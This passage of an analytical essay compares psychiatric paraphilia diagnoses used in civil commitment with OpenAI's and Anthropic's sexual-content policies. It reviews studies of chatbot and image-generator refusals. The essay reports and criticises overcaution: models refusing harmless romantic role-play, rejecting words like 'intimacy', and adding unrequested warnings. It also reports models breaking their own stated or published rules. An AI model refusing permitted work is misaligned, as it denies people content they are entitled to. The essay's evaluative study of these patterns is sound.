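A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Beech and colleagues collect figures from Levenson's 2004 study of 277 sexually violent predators in Florida and from two 2011 trials of paraphilic coercive disorder, a diagnosis then proposed for DSM-5.

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
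| Pedophilia (Florida) | 0.65 |
| Exhibitionism (Florida) | 0.47 |
| Paraphilia NOS (Florida) | 0.36 |
| Sexual sadism (Florida) | 0.30 |
| Paraphilic coercive disorder (2011 trials) | 0.68 and 0.50 |

If two evaluators each applied a label to half of the men they saw, they would agree on 50 percent of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.36 would mean that they agreed on 68 percent and disagreed about nearly one man in three, which is a lot when the label can help to confine someone for life. Reliability was higher in the two trials of the proposed diagnosis than it had been for paraphilia NOS in Florida. This suggests that written criteria help, although the evaluators and offenders were different.

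### Two diagnoses that DSM-5 left out

Paraphilic coercive disorder would have covered people aroused specifically by forcing sex on someone. Its supporters argued that such people exist, and that a defined diagnosis would help researchers and courts. It is plausible that such people exist, and First and Halon saw no reason to doubt it. A few preliminary studies had found that rapists tended to respond more strongly than other men to depictions of coercion.

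Frances and First answered that other studies pointed to a different explanation, that coercion inhibits arousal in most men but not in rapists. A man who is not put off by a victim's refusal is callous, but the refusal isn't necessarily what arouses him. Evaluators would have to distinguish the rare paraphilic rapist from men who rape because of opportunity, anger or a wish to dominate, and nobody had shown that evaluators could do this. Beech and colleagues add that arousal to coercion seems to lie on the same continuum as sadism, so a separate diagnosis might be redundant.

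The idea had first come up in 1976, and no edition since has adopted it. In the 1980s, opponents feared that the diagnosis would give rapists an excuse, but by 2011 the main fear was that it would help states detain rapists indefinitely. In both periods, the likely use of the diagnosis strongly influenced the decision, as did the weak evidence for it.

In the other proposal, Blanchard's group wanted to widen pedophilic disorder to include hebephilia, a sexual attraction to children in early puberty, typically aged 11 to 14. Beech and colleagues defend the proposal by arguing that the existing criteria are muddled. The criteria refer to prepubescent children, "generally age 13 or younger", although puberty now typically begins at around 10. Evaluators usually know a victim's age but not the child's physical development, so they tend to diagnose pedophilic disorder in men whose victims were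 12 or 13 and had already entered puberty.

Opponents thought the evidence was weak and the change would produce false diagnoses, especially in commitment cases. Prescott and Wilson (2012) replied that clear criteria could reduce false diagnoses. They cited a 2011 study of committed people whom evaluators had diagnosed with paraphilia NOS because their victims were adolescents. Of the people diagnosed, 36 percent did not meet the proposed criteria. This is a strong reply to the charge that the proposal would only increase the number of people diagnosed, but it does not establish that the attraction is a disorder.

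The association's trustees rejected the change. The blog post *Does the APA consider hebephilia to be normal?* (2013) reports that Blanchard protested in a letter asking that question. The published definition of a paraphilia suggests that the answer is no, because it describes typical interest as interest in "physically mature" partners. Sexual contact with a 12-year-old is abuse regardless of the trustees' decision.

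### Offenders without a paraphilia

Many offenders have no paraphilic disorder, which is the most basic problem with using these diagnoses to identify dangerous men. First and Halon report that in Dunsieth and colleagues' sample of 113 offenders, 58 percent had a paraphilia, 56 percent had antisocial personality disorder (a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights), and 85 percent had a substance use disorder. Some of the men had more than one of these conditions, and none of the conditions shows by itself why a man offended.

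First's estimate that fewer than a third of men who molest children have a pedophilic pattern of arousal is less certain. In 2008, First and Halon had put the share at about 40 to 50 percent, based partly on the same study, by Seto and Lalumière. Even by the higher estimate, half or more of these men lack the interest that the diagnosis describes.

Prentky, Coward and Gabriel (2008) concluded that the diagnoses in commitment cases are frequently "reflexive and indefensible", in part because the DSM was never designed to sort sex offenders into types. Defenders of commitment can answer that the courts also require evidence of past violence and future risk, so the diagnosis does not have to predict crime alone. But then the courts are relying mostly on that other evidence to identify dangerous men.

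### From detention to refusal

A developer that based its refusals on paraphilias could easily repeat the courts' mistakes. If its policy listed forbidden interests and ended with "other deviant content", graders could put any request they disliked under that heading, much as evaluators did with paraphilia NOS. A careless "or" could also make a rule too broad. A rule against "sexual or violent content", written by someone who meant sexual violence, would cover love scenes and war novels. Before training a model on the labels, developers can at least check for such problems with little effort by having two graders label the same requests separately and calculating kappa.

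The figures on offenders matter more than the drafting errors because they suggest that a rule that screens for unusual interests will miss many people who want help hurting someone and block many who don't.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the harm a mistake can do. A wrongful commitment can confine a man for the rest of his life, while a wrongful refusal withholds a story or a picture that the user may be able to get elsewhere. A developer can therefore reasonably tolerate an error rate that would be scandalous in a court. But Hendricks had a lawyer, a jury, a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt and a right to yearly review, whereas a chatbot's user usually gets a sentence or two of explanation. A badly drawn rule may also affect a very large number of people.

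The courts needed a diagnosis because the Constitution did not let them detain a man merely for being dangerous. Developers can refuse a request without one, simply because the text or image is likely to injure or wrong someone.

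## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules refuse

The usage policies of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do not mention the DSM, ICD-11 or the word "paraphilia". Most of their rules on sexual content depend on whether a minor is involved, whether a real person has agreed, and how graphic the content is. Anthropic also prohibits content related to "sexual fetishes or fantasies", which comes close to prohibiting content because the interest is unusual.

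### What OpenAI forbids its users to do

OpenAI has two main sets of rules. The usage policies set out what people may do with the company's products, and anyone who breaks them can lose access. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to respond. The two documents forbid different things, so a model may refuse a request that the usage policies allow.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". They also prohibit sexualizing anyone under 18, sexual role-play involving minors, and exposing minors to sexual material. Users may not copy a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could make people think it is authentic. The policies don't name any fetish or ban explicit content for adults. A man who asks ChatGPT for a story about his interest in women's shoes breaks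 none of these rules, even if he wants it to be graphic.

The phrase "sexual violence" could refer to help with a real assault or to a story that contains one. Most of the neighbouring entries, such as threats, terrorism and weapons, concern things that people do to each other, which suggests that it means only help with a real assault. But OpenAI does not define the phrase, so a novelist writing a rape scene could not be sure from the policies alone whether the phrase covers that scene.

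The November revision seems to have changed little for adults. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer protections for children and teenagers, and its other topics include high-stakes uses, national security and training rival models.

OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) bar merchants from listing "sex toys and fetish-focused products". This also excludes conventional sexual products, so the rule is about adult goods in general. A shop could presumably still list boots as footwear, even if some buyers have a fetish for them.

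### How the Model Spec treats erotica

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is stricter than the usage policies. Its October 2025 edition prohibits models from generating erotica, depictions of illegal or nonconsensual sexual activities, or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts where such content is appropriate. OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of those revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the erotica rule.

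OpenAI's rule covers a married couple's love scene and a rape in the same sentence, with the same exceptions for both. The DSM and ICD-11 treat consensual and nonconsensual behaviour very differently. Grouping them is defensible if the aim is only to keep both out of, say, a homework helper, but it gives a model no guidance on which is worse. The word "illegal" is also a problem, because OpenAI does not specify whose law applies, and sex between men is still a crime in dozens of countries.

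OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the approved response, the assistant writes the story and keeps the sexual tension but leaves out the explicit details. An explicit version breaks the rule, but the setting does not, even though sex on a train is unusual and would be an offence in many places. The example also suggests that a request for fiction does not automatically qualify for the "artistic" exception, but OpenAI does not explain what would.

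In another example, a user bluntly asks what happens during intercourse. OpenAI says the model should answer in biological terms and counts a refusal as a mistake. By the same reasoning, a model should explain what a fetish is if asked.

Under another exception in the Model Spec, a model should translate, summarize or correct sensitive text that a user supplies, because the user already has it and the added risk of harm is small. Someone could therefore have the model translate an explicit story into French but not write one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the exception in the February 2025 edition covered erotica but not sexual content involving minors. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider erotic text harmful in itself.

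OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override "root" rules. OpenAI can change "system" rules for particular products or users, but the businesses that build on its models cannot. Businesses and users can change the rules below these. The erotica rule is at the system level, so a business that makes a companion app for adults cannot switch it off by instructing the model. OpenAI could switch it off for customers whose age it had verified, and it gives a user's age as one reason for having a system level. It evidently thinks that whether erotica is acceptable depends on the audience. By contrast, its commitment that its models should never help create CSAM applies to every deployment.

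### Anthropic's clause on fetishes and fantasies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits explicit sexual content for everyone. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the heading "Do Not Generate Sexually Explicit Content", it prohibits:

- depicting or requesting sexual intercourse or sex acts
- generating content related to sexual fetishes or fantasies
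- facilitating, promoting or depicting incest or bestiality
- engaging in erotic chats

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited pornography and content "meant for sexual gratification", including descriptions of sexual fetishes, so the ban depended on the content's purpose. The current wording prohibits any content "related to" a fetish or fantasy. Read literally, that would cover a clinic's leaflet about fetishistic disorder or Joyal's survey of sexual fantasies.

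Anthropic presumably doesn't mean that, since the heading limits the list to explicit content. On this narrower reading, the clause still adds something to a rule against sex acts, because a graphic description of a man's arousal at a pair of shoes may not contain one. The clause would then be part of a rule based on explicitness. The word "fantasies" also fits this reading better, because most of the fantasies in Joyal's survey were common, so a ban on fantasies can hardly be a ban on unusual interests alone.

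People who label examples or review conversations may follow the clause and forget the heading. They could then refuse a mild story because it involves a fetish, while allowing an equally mild story about an ordinary romance. Anthropic could avoid this by replacing "content related to" with "explicit content about".

Anthropic's ban on depicting incest and bestiality is also broad. Taken literally, it would cover a retelling of *Oedipus Rex*. Anthropic does not seem to have taken its list from psychiatry, since incest between adults is not one of the eight paraphilic disorders that DSM-5 names. Some of the company's other prohibitions have exceptions, such as the one for authorized security research in its hacking rules. Its list on sexual content has none, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec makes exceptions for artistic and scientific contexts.

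Anthropic's policy also prohibits content that promotes, trivializes or glorifies sexual violence. That wording would allow a novel that treats rape seriously, although the ban on depicting sex acts would still cover an explicit scene. The policy prohibits nonconsensual intimate imagery, tools for making it, and the sexualization of minors, including in fiction and role-play.

Anthropic's published policy applies these prohibitions to all users, including businesses that build on Claude and their customers. Those businesses can set stricter rules but cannot lift any of the prohibitions. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for some government customers, and it has programs that adjust its safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it names no such program for adult fiction.

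Some competitors allow more. TechSpot contrasts OpenAI's caution with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which it describes as famous for a "Spicy mode" and less strict guardrails.

### The rules compared

The table sorts the clauses by what triggers them.

| Trigger | OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minor | Sexualizing anyone under 18; sexual role-play involving minors; exposing minors to sexual content | Creating CSAM, in any deployment | Sexualizing or fetishizing anyone under 18, including in fiction |
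| Lack of consent | Sexual violence | Depicting nonconsensual sex, outside excepted contexts | Promoting, trivializing or glorifying sexual violence |
| A real person | Nonconsensual intimate content; deceptive use of a likeness; harassment | Sexual deepfakes and revenge porn | Nonconsensual intimate imagery; harassment |
| Explicitness | No ban for adults | Erotica, outside excepted contexts | Sex acts; erotic chats |
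| An unusual interest | None named | None named in the erotica rule | Fetishes or fantasies; incest; bestiality |

OpenAI and Anthropic agree most closely about minors. Both set the limit at 18, and Anthropic specifies that this applies regardless of local law. A sexual story about a 16-year-old would violate both companies' rules, even though the DSM does not define attraction to 16-year-olds as pedophilia.

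The two companies' rules differ more over adults. OpenAI's documents give no reason to refuse a mild story in which one adult admires another's boots, but Anthropic's fetish clause might. If a married couple ask for a graphic account of conventional sex, OpenAI's usage policies permit the request, but under its Model Spec the model should tone the story down. Anthropic prohibits the graphic version. Both companies' harassment rules apply to a suggestive but tame story about a named colleague, written to be passed around the office, provided the model can tell what the story is for.

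The couple's request is the hardest to justify refusing on grounds of harm, because both are adults, both want the story, and nobody else is in it. OpenAI seemed to accept this when it announced that it would allow erotica for adults.

### The adult mode that OpenAI announced and shelved

In May 2024, OpenAI wrote in the first Model Spec that it was exploring whether to allow sexual content in "age-appropriate contexts". It relaxed the wording in February 2025. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the new edition's statement that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". "Prohibited" was the strictest of several categories. Erotica was in a milder category called "sensitive", which models could still produce only in particular circumstances.

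In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. TechSpot reports that he emphasized that ChatGPT would not become a porn generator. In the Model Spec published later that month, OpenAI kept the erotica rule but said it was exploring a "grown-up mode" because users and developers supported the idea. The company would still prohibit sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

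OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*, and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch a second time. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reports that OpenAI still intended to release the mode but wanted to work first on higher priorities, such as making its models more intelligent and personalized.

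Advisers had meanwhile been warning against it. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that they feared unhealthy emotional attachment and mentioned suicides linked to chatbots. They also worried that failed age checks could let millions of minors see explicit content.

On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pushback from those three groups. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. TechSpot says OpenAI was refocusing on other products, which was also the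 reason OpenAI gave for closing its video app Sora that week. These reasons are compatible, but it is hard to tell from outside which was decisive.

OpenAI did not announce an adult mode in its Model Release Notes over the next five months. This is weak evidence that the mode stayed shelved, because the notes mainly cover new models and changes to them.

OpenAI's choice was about explicit content in general and who might receive it. None of the reported objections concerned fetishes or other unusual interests. A user could become just as attached to a chatbot that wrote only conventional love scenes, and explicit scenes of any kind would be a problem if a child got past the age check.

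### Age, reputation and payments

A chatbot usually doesn't know how old its user is. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) announced the rollout of a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. If the prediction is uncertain or information is missing, ChatGPT gives the user the version meant for teenagers, which takes extra care with sexualized role-play and explicit content. Adults given this version by mistake can verify their age.

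This system can mistake an adult for a teenager or a teenager for an adult, and OpenAI has chosen to make more of the first mistake, which is milder. The adult loses some content until they prove their age, while the teenager may see material that was never meant for them. Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes with hundreds of millions of users. If, say, 20 million were minors and the system wrongly classified one in twenty as adults, a million minors would get the adult version. That is a good reason to be cautious with explicit content, but it applies equally to conventional sex and fetishes.

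Uncertainty about users' ages cannot be Anthropic's only reason for prohibiting erotica. In its child-safety guidance for developers, Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to people aged 18 and over. Some minors may still get past that limit, and businesses can build products for minors on Claude. But Anthropic could let businesses with reliable age checks offer erotica, and its policy doesn't allow this. The policy states a general aim of preventing real-world harm but gives no specific reason for banning sexual content.

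OpenAI is more open about its commercial motives. One of the three goals in the Model Spec is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI could lose customers over a newspaper headline about an obscene chatbot, even if the conversation had hurt nobody. Its advertising policies also exclude adult content, including dating apps and sexual health products, though few people think an advertisement for a dating app injures anyone who sees it. OpenAI says its stricter standards for sensitive categories are meant to protect "user trust and brand safety".

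Reputation is a legitimate concern for a business, but it can again make atypicality a reason for refusal. A story about a shoe fetish may embarrass a company more than a story about ordinary sex just because the headline would be funnier. A developer that refuses content to avoid embarrassment will therefore tend to refuse unusual content first, even if its written rules never mention unusual interests.

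OpenAI's shopping rules give only limited support to the common suspicion that payment firms are behind restrictions on sexual content. People often suspect these firms because card networks can refuse to serve adult businesses. One list in the rules covers goods and services that payment networks commonly restrict, such as debt relief, cryptocurrency and timeshares. Pornography and fetish products are on a different list, for which OpenAI gives no such explanation. Payment firms may still have influenced that list, but OpenAI has not said they did. Neither company's usage policy mentions app stores, which are another common suspect.

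### Complaints of paternalism and of exploitation

Some users think the rules treat adults like children. OpenAI's usage policies permit explicit content for adults, but its Model Spec prohibits the model from writing it. A post on OpenAI's community forum sums up this inconsistency in its title, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.* The user who posted it had asked ChatGPT about the adult mode, and ChatGPT replied that it would never allow explicit content. That reply is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, but the user also asked what OpenAI counts as erotica, which the Model Spec does not define.

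OpenAI has itself made a version of the argument against paternalism. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the day the Financial Times reported the end of the adult mode, warns that if OpenAI's models obeyed instructions according to the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about how models should weigh instructions in general, not about sexual content. Still, a company with that worry should be uncomfortable refusing harmless erotica unless its reasons, such as age and attachment, don't require a moral view of the content.

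The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American advocacy group, has the opposite objection. In a July 2024 report, it said it was shocking that OpenAI was even exploring sexual content, and pointed out that the company had publicly committed to principles for preventing child sexual abuse with generative AI.

Written erotica about adults does not in itself break a commitment to prevent child abuse. The group's objection depends on the further claim that allowing sexual content for adults makes abusive content more likely, for example because a model that writes freely about sex becomes worse at recognizing when a character is a child. That is possible, and a developer could test it before launching an adult mode. The concern is more pressing for image generators, which can turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual picture. Text about invented adults does not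 sexualize a real person, and a rule that treats it like those pictures blocks a good deal of harmless use while providing little protection.

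## What chatbots and image generators refused when tested

Models don't always follow their developers' written rules about what to refuse. Academics, journalists and a software company have tested how chatbots and image generators respond to sexual requests. The models differed widely, and at least one wrote text that its developer's policy prohibits. It is much harder to tell from these tests whether any model refuses a request because the interest behind it is unusual. Developers have released newer models since most of the tests, so the results mainly show how such systems can behave.

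### Twenty role-play requests at four levels of explicitness

In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in April and May 2025. Each model received 20 role-play requests: five romantic, five mildly suggestive, five explicit and five graphic. Each also received 8 requests for information on subjects such as safe sex and consent, and 4 control questions on unrelated subjects such as renewable energy. Lai scored the replies to the role-play requests from 0, for an outright refusal, to 4, for a description of sexual activity.

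Claude refused all 20 requests, including one to play a girlfriend watching a sunset. GPT-4o joined in the romantic scenes and steered more explicit requests back toward romance. Gemini wrote the romantic and suggestive scenes, gave mixed responses to the explicit requests and refused all five graphic ones. DeepSeek sometimes promised to keep things respectful and then wrote a sensual scene in the same reply.

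The models also responded differently to the same requests. For one mildly suggestive request, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o scored 1, and Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 4. Gemini and DeepSeek gave less sexual replies to one of the explicit requests, scoring 3 and 1 respectively.

Lai warns that so few requests may not represent sexual requests in general. The findings on DeepSeek need extra caution because Lai cites its reply to one request both as a flat refusal and as an example of a sensual scene. The findings on Claude, which refused 20 times, are less doubtful.

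The sample requests all concern ordinary sex or romance with an invented girlfriend, so the test can't show how the models treat unusual interests. The chatbot was also asked to play the user's partner, which is different from writing a story about two other people. The sunset scene involved no graphic content or fetish, so Claude's refusal looks like a refusal of romantic role-play as such. Claude might still have written a love story about two invented characters.

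### Newer models

All four companies have replaced the models Lai tested. *NSFW Model Testing Details*, from Novelcrafter, which sells writing software to novelists, is the most recent comparison of named models. Staff set up a short novel with characters and a setting, and asked seven models in June 2026 to write scenes for it. They used the software's ordinary instructions, which contain nothing to encourage sexual content or get around a model's restrictions.

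| Model | Sex hinted at | Sex described, but not graphically |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Needed guidance | Wrote it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needed guidance | Avoided it |
| DeepSeek 4 Flash | Wrote it | Needed guidance |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Wrote it | Refused |
| GPT-5.5 | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Grok 4.3 | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Wrote it | Needed guidance |

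"Avoided it" means that the model accepted the request but softened or skipped the sexual part. Novelcrafter also defined a graphic level but published no results for it. The test was small, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the more explicit scene more readily than the milder one. No sensible rule would produce that result, so it may be due to chance or to how the scenes were worded.

Novelcrafter's scale also mixes unusual interests with explicitness. It allows "mild kinks" only from the middle level up and puts "heavier kinks" at the graphic level. If a model refused a scene at the graphic level, nobody could tell whether it did so because of the kink or the explicit detail.

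Another test found Claude Opus 4.6 even more willing. Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026) reports that the American technology site TechCrunch asked it directly for explicit text ten times, and it complied every time. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits such text for everyone, so a user who had read only the policy would have predicted Opus 4.6's behaviour wrongly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had refused even a sunset date, but the two tests differed too much to measure the change between the models. Anthropic has since released successors to Opus 4.6.

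Refusals can also change while a model keeps its name. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce encyclopedia text on 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less than its predecessor GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. But in early September 2025 it began refusing text about medication abortion, a change OpenAI had not announced. Results from tests of erotica requests, which this study did not include, could go out of date in the same way without anyone noticing.

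### The words that DALL-E 3 rejected

The best evidence about words for unusual interests comes from a study of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 for a five-week study in 2024. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 image requests, or about 19 percent.

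The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each word was associated with rejection:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that DALL-E 3 rejects a request, and each x represents a word in the request. A positive b for a word means that requests containing it had higher odds of rejection, given their other words.

The 40 words most strongly associated with rejection included "fetish", "kink" and "erotic", as well as "female", "police", "knives", "robot" and "banana". The 40 most strongly associated with acceptance included "safe" and "male".

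A word can get onto the list because of the words that usually accompany it or because of the picture DALL-E 3 produced in response, which presumably explains why "banana" is there. The researchers couldn't check how revealing the pictures were because they didn't store them. People who type "fetish" probably ask for more revealing pictures than people who type "tree", so a filter based only on explicitness would also reject prompts containing "fetish" more often.

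The estimates for single words are unreliable too, because the analysis included 2,088 words but only 2,092 requests. A standard penalty on large estimates made the model possible to fit, but it can't make up for having so little data per word. The researchers also counted every repetition of a request, so one persistent artist could strongly affect the estimate for a word. Taylor and colleagues warn that the analysis is not "a comprehensive audit" and offer it only as support for what the artists told them.

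One artist who makes homoerotic work said GPT-4 "really broke" when asked about eroticism, bondage or kink. He also asked DALL-E 3 for a picture of "intimacy" 24 times. It rejected the request five times, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. The word "intimacy" is neither graphic nor unusual, so those rejections are hard to defend under any of the three kinds of rule, unless DALL-E 3 had drawn something explicit that he hadn't requested.

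Several artists concluded that the systems treated queer sexuality itself as unsafe. That would be a serious fault, but the study can't confirm it because nobody submitted matching requests about straight couples. OpenAI has since replaced both DALL-E 3 and this version of GPT-4.

### Warnings about restricted books

A model can treat sexual subjects differently without refusing. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books in February 2026 and collected 40,800 replies. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast.

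The models refused in only 30 replies, or 0.07 percent, and 27 of those were about the restricted books. They more often added warnings, such as a note about mature content. On average, 44.6 percent of replies about restricted books and 33.3 percent of replies about other books contained a warning.

Some of that gap comes from the questions. The largest difference, 19 percentage points, appeared when the researchers asked why people had challenged a book. An accurate answer would often have to mention the book's mature content, and the keyword search would count that as a warning. The models also mentioned sexual content in 87.5 percent of replies about restricted books, although the researchers estimate that only about 65 percent of those books contain any. The researchers interpret this as a stereotype about restricted books. But the keyword search might also count replies saying that a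 book contains no sex.

The models almost never refused, which is solid evidence that they would discuss sexual books. The researchers did not ask for sexual scenes, so the study does not show whether the models would write them. The study also groups very different books under "sexual content", including *Fifty Shades of Grey*, about bondage between adults, and *Lolita*, about a man who abuses a 12-year-old girl. Comparing the replies about those two kinds of book would have been more useful here than the overall average. Several of the six models now have successors, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

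### Languages, websites and programming interfaces

The answer a user gets also depends on where and how they ask. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues put 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models from 12 locations, and collected more than 700,000 replies. They counted refusals and evasive or partial answers as moderation. The models moderated sexual content more than politics or religion, but how much they moderated it varied by model. On the German queries about sexuality, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated nearly twice as often as Grok 2, though both models are now old.

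The researchers deliberately chose statements that were controversial or taboo in each country. That is a sensible way to find moderation, but taboo subjects can be harmless or abusive, and a category average doesn't separate the two.

In *Dual Standards*, a smaller study, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared companies' chat websites with their programming interfaces, which let other businesses' software use a model. They submitted 100 statements, 20 of them about sexuality and gender, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes during one week in October 2025. Two human raters, two AI models and an automatic classifier then judged the replies.

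The evidence that the website is more restrictive than the programming interface is weak for Gemini and somewhat better for ChatGPT. On sexuality, GPT-4o, one of the AI judges, found Gemini's website seven times as likely as its programming interface to give the more moderated reply, but with only 20 statements, that ratio could come from seven statements against one. Over all 100 statements, the human raters found Gemini's website more restrictive in 6 cases and its programming interface in 4. The classifier gave the opposite result for Gemini, marking 89 percent of the replies from the programming interface as moderated and 78 percent of those from the website. For ChatGPT, all the judges found the website more restrictive, though the human raters found only a very small difference.

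If a chatbot refuses different requests on its website than through its programming interface, the company may have added filters to the website, or the two may be running different models. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found that ChatGPT's app was serving a different model from the one they had tested through the programming interface. Anyone who tests refusals should therefore record which of the two they used, as well as the model's name, and shouldn't assume that a result from one applies to the other.

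### Models measured against rules they state themselves

Another way to test a model is to ask it for its rules and then check whether it follows them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which now have successors. The study asked each model when it would refuse requests in 45 categories, then compared its answers with its behaviour in 47,496 observations. A model's score is the share of testable requests on which it followed its stated rule.

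The scores ranged from 0.25 for Llama to 0.80 for o4-mini. Most violations occurred when a model complied despite its stated rule of always refusing. The score for o4-mini is a little inflated because Mittal left out the 13 of 45 categories for which it gave no usable rule.

Sexual violence and child exploitation were among the more consistently refused categories. DeepSeek wrote that it would refuse anything that "depicts, describes, or promotes sexual violence", however the user framed the request. Taken literally, that rule would cover a serious novel with a rape scene. But a model's description of its own rules is generated text, and it may not match what the developer wrote or trained for.

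The test also counts every request in its main set as clearly harmful, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. A model whose stated policy is to refuse religious advocacy is inconsistent if it writes the post, but the post hurts nobody. Measuring consistency is useful, but it doesn't show whether the policy is a good one.

### Tests that varied harm

A few tests come closer to separating harmful requests from merely sexual ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) has a sexual category that includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. Claude 3 Opus rejected many harmless requests in other categories but fewer in the sexual one. Models from Mistral accepted more than half of the harmful sexual requests. These models are now old, and the test did not separate ordinary sexual interests from unusual ones.

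*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write persuasive text on harmful topics, including child sexual abuse. Such text can be dangerous without being graphic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results don't show how the models respond to requests about harmless fetishes.

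The Guardian tested image generators in October 2026, after a French politician posted a photograph of a Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from a computer-generated portrait. Gemini declined one request because the woman had not consented, but granted another that had the same result. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) adds that the chatbots refused some requests to remove dresses.

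The portrait did not show a real woman, so the test wronged nobody. But a woman who wears a hijab may feel violated by a picture that uncovers her hair, even though it is not explicit. A filter that detects only nudity would miss such a picture.

For *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), researchers asked models whether they agreed with everyday moral statements, which happened to cover both unusual sexual interests and conventional sex. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B declined to judge either. Asked whether "weird sexual fantasies" are wrong, it answered as though the user wanted help with sexual exploitation. Asked whether sex between married couples is normal, it replied that it couldn't help with sexual activity between adults and minors. It evidently reacted to the subject of sex, even when the sex was conventional. But these are two replies from a model that Meta has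 since replaced.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether a model's refusals depend on unusual interest or on harm, researchers would have to vary the two independently while keeping explicitness the same. For example, they could request four equally mild stories. Two would be about invented adults who both consent, and two would be about a named colleague who has not agreed to appear in them, requested by a user who wants to pass them around the office. One story in each pair would involve an unusual interest.

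| Request | Atypicality-based rule | Explicitness-based rule | Harm-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented couple, conventional romance | Write | Write | Write |
| Invented couple, one admires the other's boots | Refuse | Write | Write |
| Named colleague, conventional romance | Write | Write | Refuse |
| Named colleague, someone admires her boots | Refuse | Write | Refuse |

If the researchers made all four stories equally graphic, a system following the explicitness-based rule would refuse all four, and the predictions of the other two rules would not change. The harmful requests involve a real person because people disagree about whether a story about invented people can harm anyone.

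Real models will probably follow a mixture of rules, so the refusal rates matter more than any single answer. Suppose that a model refused 5 percent of the conventional stories about invented couples and 35 percent of the ones about boots, and that the figures for the colleague were 70 and 80 percent. The average effect of the unusual interest would be:

((35 − 5) + (80 − 70)) / 2 = 20 percentage points

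The average effect of harm would be:

((70 − 5) + (80 − 35)) / 2 = 55 percentage points

This imaginary model's refusals would depend mainly on harm, but it would also refuse harmless requests more often when they involved an interest in boots. The comparison between the two invented couples would show this most clearly, because both requests are harmless. When a model already refuses most harmful requests, an unusual interest can't raise the refusal rate much further.

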